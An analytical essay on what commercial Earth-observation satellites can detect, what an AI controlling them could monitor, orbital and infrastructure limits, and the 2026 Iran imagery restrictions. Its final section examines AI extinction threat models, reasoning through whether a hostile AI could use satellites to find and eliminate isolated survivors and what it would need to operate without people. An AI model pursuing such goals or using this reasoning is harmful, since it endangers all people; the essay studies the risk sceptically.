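Suppose an expedition finishes a few metal buildings on the Antarctic coast at 75 degrees south in the last days of March. From about 30 March to 13 September, the sun there at 10:30 is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, which is below the Doves' limit. The buildings could stand for 167 days before a Dove photographed them, and by then wind and snow would have erased any vehicle tracks from the autumn.

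Darkness causes most of the delay, so radar would shorten it, but more Doves or sharper ones would not. Radar satellites pass often at such latitudes, and a customer who suspected something at those coordinates could probably get a radar image within a day or two. The VIIRS sensors, which record faint visible light, might also pick up a station's outdoor lamps. Each has a swath of about 3,000 km and passes within view of a place at 75 degrees at least eight times a day.

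However, somebody would have to order the radar image or look for a new light on an empty coast. Better analysis of the free data would help, and such analysis is easier here than in most places because almost nothing else on the ice is built or lit.

### Which activities come to light within days

People now notice new activity within days mainly where they have set up a search for it or where a crisis has drawn their attention. The largest example may be in Brazil. Marshall told the Council on Foreign Relations that a program checks 8 million square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon every day for the start of new roads, and that police stop illegal clearing about ten times a day. His figure is closer to the area of the whole country than to the area of its Amazon region, which is about 5 million square kilometres, and he did not say how many roads the program misses. But new roads are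 a good thing to search for, because a road into intact forest is long, straight and hard to mistake for anything natural, and it appears before most of the felling. Large fires and ships that transmit their positions are also noticed within hours or days.

In a second group of cases, someone could find the activity within days, but usually no one does. This group includes large construction under clear skies, metal buildings in the polar night, and a silent ship whose last position is known, though finding the ship would take much more effort. The cost of computing does not explain this well. According to Wageningen University & Research, producing the RADD alerts on a monthly basis costs about $0.0075 per square kilometre, and at that rate a run over all the Earth's land would cost about $1.1 million. It is harder to decide what counts as unusual outside a forest and to pay for checking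 the false alarms.

The activities that leave no adequate trace are small, take place under a roof or canopy, or end before the next usable view. Examples are a dozen people in a farmhouse, a workshop in an existing shed, and a lorry that comes and goes between passes. Persistent coverage would catch the lorry if it were in the open, but not the people or the workshop.

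## What an AI with access to these satellites could monitor

Most of the delay at Yumen came after the pictures were taken, while they sat in an archive that nobody searched. An AI system could search all of them. What else it could do would depend on whether it had an ordinary customer's access, ran one operator's satellites, or commanded several fleets together.

### Three degrees of access

With a customer's account, an AI could download each day's Dove images of the areas it subscribed to and order sharper pictures. It would have to pay for each picture it ordered and compete with other customers for the satellite's time. A detector that wrongly flagged only one hectare of land in a million would raise about 15,000 false alarms a day worldwide, but at $300 a picture, $1 million a month buys only about 110 pictures a day to check them. The satellite operator also knows what each customer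 has ordered and can turn any order down.

An AI that directed an operator's scheduling would not have to pay for images or queue for them. This would make little difference with the Doves, which photograph the land they cross whoever is in charge, but a great deal at Vantor, where the AI could decide where to use all 3.5 million square kilometres of 30 cm imagery each day, an area slightly larger than India. It would also have Vantor's archive, which NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026) puts at more than 125 petabytes, going back to 1999. The order book would show it which places other people find suspicious.

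An AI that commanded several fleets could also use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and receivers that detect radio signals. It could keep two companies from photographing the same airfield while the next valley goes unrecorded. It could easily pass a location from one fleet to another, because Vantor states that its images are accurate to 5 m, which is less than the width of two Dove pixels. But even ten fleets with Vantor's capacity at 30 cm would need more than four cloudless days to photograph all land once, and fewer than ten such fleets exist.

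Nobody has this kind of command today, since even Vantor's Cortex software can direct only those satellites whose owners have agreed to connect them.

### Automation already in use

Software already does much of the work between an order for an image and the result, and some of that work now happens in orbit. Planet's Pelican-5 and Pelican-6 satellites, launched in November 2025, carry Nvidia Jetson processors, which are small computers built to run AI models. An 8 by 8 km image with 50 cm pixels and six colour bands takes up about 3 gigabytes before compression. A list of the positions of 1,000 vehicles in it takes up perhaps 20 kilobytes, so a satellite that analyses its own images can send down its findings in a fraction of a second. It must first come within range of a ground station or relay satellite, though, and the processor can examine only images that someone has told the Pelican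 to take.

Planet also wants to train AI models on its archive, which Marshall calls "large earth models" by analogy with large language models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a model that detected one kind of object used to take many months to train and often worked in only one region. With a language model that can interpret images, he said, a user without expertise can ask questions about a place in ordinary words, or have the model write a whole monitoring program.

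Marshall runs the company that would sell this, and he gave no test results. He was more careful about what the images contain, saying that a model can estimate soil moisture and tell one crop from another but can't replace a soil sample.

### What AI would change

The largest change would be that an AI could examine every image. A block of 1,000 by 1,000 Dove pixels covers 9 square kilometres, so about 17 million blocks cover all the Earth's land. Assuming an AI model could examine each block for a hundredth of a cent, examining all land once would cost about $1,700. A large company or a government could easily afford to do this every day, even at 100 times that price.

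Checking the alarms is harder, and a capable AI would help more there than the SMART programme's detectors could. If each of 15,000 daily alarms took ten minutes to check against older images and other data, the checks would take 2,500 hours a day, the work of more than 300 analysts. An AI could run them in parallel and order high-resolution images only for the few hundred changes it could not explain.

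Giving one model all the work makes its mistakes harder to catch. A thousand analysts make different mistakes, so one may notice what another has overlooked. If a single model misclassifies a certain kind of building as a greenhouse, it will do so on every continent, every day, and more copies of it will make the same mistake.

An AI redirecting satellites would often get an image no sooner than a human scheduler, because both have to wait for the next pass. At 36 degrees latitude, Vantor's satellites can photograph a site about every 40 minutes during the day. An AI that sent the order within a second would wait 20 minutes on average, or until morning if the alarm came at dusk. A human scheduler who took ten minutes would catch the same daytime pass three times out of four. The AI would have a clearer advantage if it had to rank thousands of alarms at once, because nobody could draw up a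 sensible schedule for all of them by hand in ten minutes.

The AI could also search nine years of archived daily Dove images, for about $5.6 million at the same assumed price. An analyst who had learned to recognise a new kind of site could ask it to find every earlier example on land. Such a search might have shown Lewis and Eveleth the 11 months of earlier work at Yumen that they missed at first. It would find sharp pictures only of places that a tasked satellite had photographed.

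### What AI would leave unchanged

No software can recover an image of ground under cloud, a roof or a forest canopy, because no light from it reached the camera. Commercial radar can image the ground through cloud, but not through a roof or a forest canopy.

Better scheduling can't do much to change the orbits either. To rotate the plane of its orbit by an angle θ, a satellite moving at speed v has to change its velocity by 2v × sin(θ/2). At 7.6 km a second, a 10-degree rotation requires a change of 1.3 km a second, several times what an imaging satellite's fuel typically allows. An AI running a fleet would therefore have nearly the same passes to work with as human operators.

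Pixel size is an equally hard limit. Seen from above, a person fills about 1% of a Dove pixel. If the person's clothes reflect 60% of the light and the soil reflects 20%, the pixel brightens by less than half a percentage point, and ordinary ground varies by more than that from one pixel to the next. Sharpening programs can make an image look more detailed, but they add the detail based on what similar scenes usually contain, so a hut that appears only in the sharpened version may not exist.

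### What could and could not be monitored

The table assumes an AI that can examine every image and direct several fleets, including radar.

| Subject | How well the AI could monitor it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Large construction | Well, usually within days in dry regions | Cloud |
| New roads through forest | Well | Cloud, and canopy over narrow tracks |
| Known ports and airfields | Well, many times a day | Fewer sharp views at night |
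| Ships that transmit | Well, about once an hour | Ships that stop transmitting |
| Large fires | Well, within hours | Thick cloud |
| Silent ships in mid-ocean | Partly | The area to search |
| Small camps | Poorly | Pixel size and tree cover |
| Identities | Not at all | Pixel size |
| Interiors of buildings | Only through traces outside | Roofs |
| Each person's movements | Not at all | Pixel size and gaps between views |

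An AI with access to these satellites would struggle to follow one person through a city. Someone walking at 5 km/h can cover 3.3 km between images taken 40 minutes apart, so they could be anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometres. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, some 170,000 others share that area. Most of them are indoors, and at 30 cm resolution a person outdoors is only one or two pixels across. Telephone networks and street cameras can follow people much better, but an AI with satellite access would not automatically have access to them.

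### Ground stations, staff and replacement satellites

The satellites carry solar panels and would keep running for a while without human help, but the rest of the system is on the ground. Marshall puts Planet's image flow at about 30 terabytes a day, all of which must pass through ground stations. If a satellite has to be at least 10 degrees above a station's horizon to reach it, a satellite 500 km up must be within about 1,560 km of the station. If the stations lost power, the Doves could keep taking pictures until their memory filled up, but nobody would receive the images.

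Planet also needs people. Alta Grove (2026) quotes Marshall as saying that the company has hundreds of employees in Europe and a mission control centre in Berlin, where it is opening a factory to roughly double its production capacity. Operators have to repair software faults, avoid collisions and keep the Doves evenly spaced. They adjust the spacing by turning some of the Doves to increase air resistance. Otherwise the Doves would bunch together and leave gaps in the daily coverage.

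A Dove lasts about four to five years in orbit, so a fleet of 180 loses around 40 a year. The 36 SuperDoves that Planet launched in November 2025 replaced roughly one year's losses. If launches stopped and the satellites' ages were evenly spread, the fleet would fall below 81, the minimum for a daily picture at the equator, after about two and a half years. After about four years it would be down to 20, enough for a picture every four days.

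The margin may already be smaller than this. Marshall speaks of a couple of hundred satellites, but Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, counted only 97 on the company's public list of orbits in September. The list may be incomplete, but if it is complete, daily coverage would last only about nine months without new launches, even if all 97 are SuperDoves.

Vantor's satellites last much longer, and three that were launched between 2007 and 2009 are still in orbit. If launches stopped, daily imaging of all land would therefore end years before close-up imaging of chosen places.

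Some of the computing could move into orbit. Marshall said Planet would launch a demonstration data centre in 2026 as part of its work with Google, and he expects most spending on computing to go to data centres in space within ten years. His interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, pointed out that a European Space Agency study had given a date of 2050 for only a gigawatt of data centres in orbit. Orbital data centres would reduce the need for power on the ground, but someone would still have to build and launch their replacements.

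### The imagery restrictions of 2026

Customers can suddenly lose access to new images. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then extended the delay to 14 days for some areas, according to KeepTrack. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Planet as saying it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images as "tactical leverage".

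On 4 April, Planet told customers about a much stricter rule. It would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, with the restriction backdated to 9 March, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this. Under what Planet called a "managed access model" (The Wire, 2026), it would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

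Marshall described the policy as the kind of delay Planet usually imposes during a conflict. He said nearly all "critical clients" kept immediate access, but did not say who they were. Journalists evidently lost it. Bellingcat's head of research told GIJN that even the two-week delay slowed verification and made its early findings less certain. A 14-day delay alone rules out a near-continuous watch for users without immediate access.

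Vantor, by contrast, told Reuters, which published Shakil's report, that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own policy. That policy can restrict who may order new pictures, or buy old ones, of areas where American and allied forces are operating. The difference between a government request and a company policy may matter less than it seems, because the US government is these companies' largest customer, as Militarnyi notes. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the restrictions covered wide areas, including some where no American forces are officially stationed.

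This probably did not keep pictures from Iran. American officials suspected that Iran was choosing targets from commercial images, but the Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any from an American company and noted that Iran has other sources. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered images of the same places. Journalists also filled part of the gap. Kelevitch reports that the Washington Post used pictures in Iranian media to show that 15 American bases had been hit and to count at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment.

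Planet's Doves kept photographing the region while the company restricted the release of images, so it could reopen access to about 250,000 of them in July. An AI with access to Planet's internal archive would have had those images all along, while one with an ordinary customer's account would have gone without them for up to four months.

### The legal powers behind the limits

Governments can order private satellite operators to limit imaging, as well as ask them to. Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* traces this authority to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which obliges states to authorise and supervise their private operators in space. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licence for any private imaging system operated from within the country, or by an American anywhere. The government can then order a licensee to stop collecting or distributing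 certain images by issuing a limited-operations directive, better known as shutter control. Under the regulations in force in 2017, it could reserve such data for itself and for recipients it had approved (Code of Federal Regulations (2017)).

The current rules are looser. In May 2020 the Commerce Department replaced the old ones with a final rule (Federal Register, 2020) intended to keep the United States the "flag of choice" for such companies. National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing* explains that the department now exempts "Tier 1" systems from shutter control. Their images are substantially the same as those available from foreign sources, so restricting the American company would achieve little.

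The Doves may well belong in this tier, since a Chinese satellite takes pictures that are nearly as sharp. If so, the government could not have ordered Planet to withhold its Dove images under these rules, which would explain why Shakil reports a request rather than a directive.

The US government has other ways to restrict access to satellite images. After the attacks of September 2001, its mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of Afghanistan. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment limits how sharp American companies' images of Israel may be. KeepTrack calls it the only such rule for a single country in American law, and says regulators relaxed the limit from 2 m to 40 cm after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images. The House Intelligence Committee has now asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan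 to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

These powers apply only to companies within a government's reach. They would constrain an AI that bought its images from American operators, but not one that could also draw on Chinese fleets, unless Beijing imposed the same limits at the same time.

### Whether satellites would let a hostile AI find isolated survivors

Some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI might try to wipe out humanity. One of the main reasons for thinking it would fail is that isolated groups might survive, so the dispute depends partly on how well satellites could find them.

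Michael Vermeer led *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or extreme greenhouse warming.

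Vermeer calls isolated communities "the key limitation" for pandemics. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause human extinction would therefore have to act again after the first catastrophe. He lists four things it would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. His article does not mention satellites.

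*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the darker one, an AI kills most people with biological weapons, and drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers. A respondent quoted by Imagining the Digital Future cites the scenario as an account of how a rogue AI could end humanity "quite quickly". The scenario describes the drone attacks in one sentence and doesn't explain how the drones would find the survivors.

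Satellite search could seem to supply the missing explanation. The argument needs four premises:

1. The satellites, and the AI that uses them, keep working after most people have died.
2. Every surviving group leaves marks that the satellites can record.
3. The AI can tell those marks from everything else on the ground.
4. It finds every group that could rebuild a population.

A collapse would quickly threaten the ground stations, the power supply and the staff. According to RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The Existential Risk Observatory, which disputes RAND's conclusions, replies that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry. But a patient AI could not rely on today's satellites, because the Doves would be gone within about five years. To keep watching, it would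 need machines that could run power stations and build and launch satellites without human help. Vermeer's fourth requirement includes much of this, and an AI that met it would hardly depend on commercial imagery.

At first, many survivors would leave little to photograph if they lived on stored food in existing buildings or camped under trees. They would become easier to find over time, because a community that lasts for years will probably clear land, build or farm. Satellite images are therefore a weak way to find small groups in the early months, but a much better way to find large settlements later.

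It is hard to say whether an emptied world would make the search easier. Most of the harvests, building work and traffic that cause false alarms today would stop, so a newly cut field would stand out more than it does now. But fires would burn unchecked, roofs would fall in and forest would spread over farmland, and these changes would show up in the images too. The AI would also have few examples to learn from, since nobody has photographed such a landscape.

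Completeness is the hardest demand to meet. If the AI finds each group with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of finding all n of them is q^n. If q is 99%, that chance is 37% for 100 groups and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 groups. Repeating the search would raise q for groups that cloud had hidden on the first attempt, but not for those under a roof or a canopy.

An AI would also not need satellites to find inhabited islands, polar stations and remote villages, which are already on maps. Satellites could help only in finding unmapped groups that leave large marks in the open, and nobody knows how many survivors would live that way.

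All of this concerns the death of the last surviving groups. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also includes scenarios in which "almost all" humans die. An AI could cause a catastrophe of that size without finding any hidden camps.
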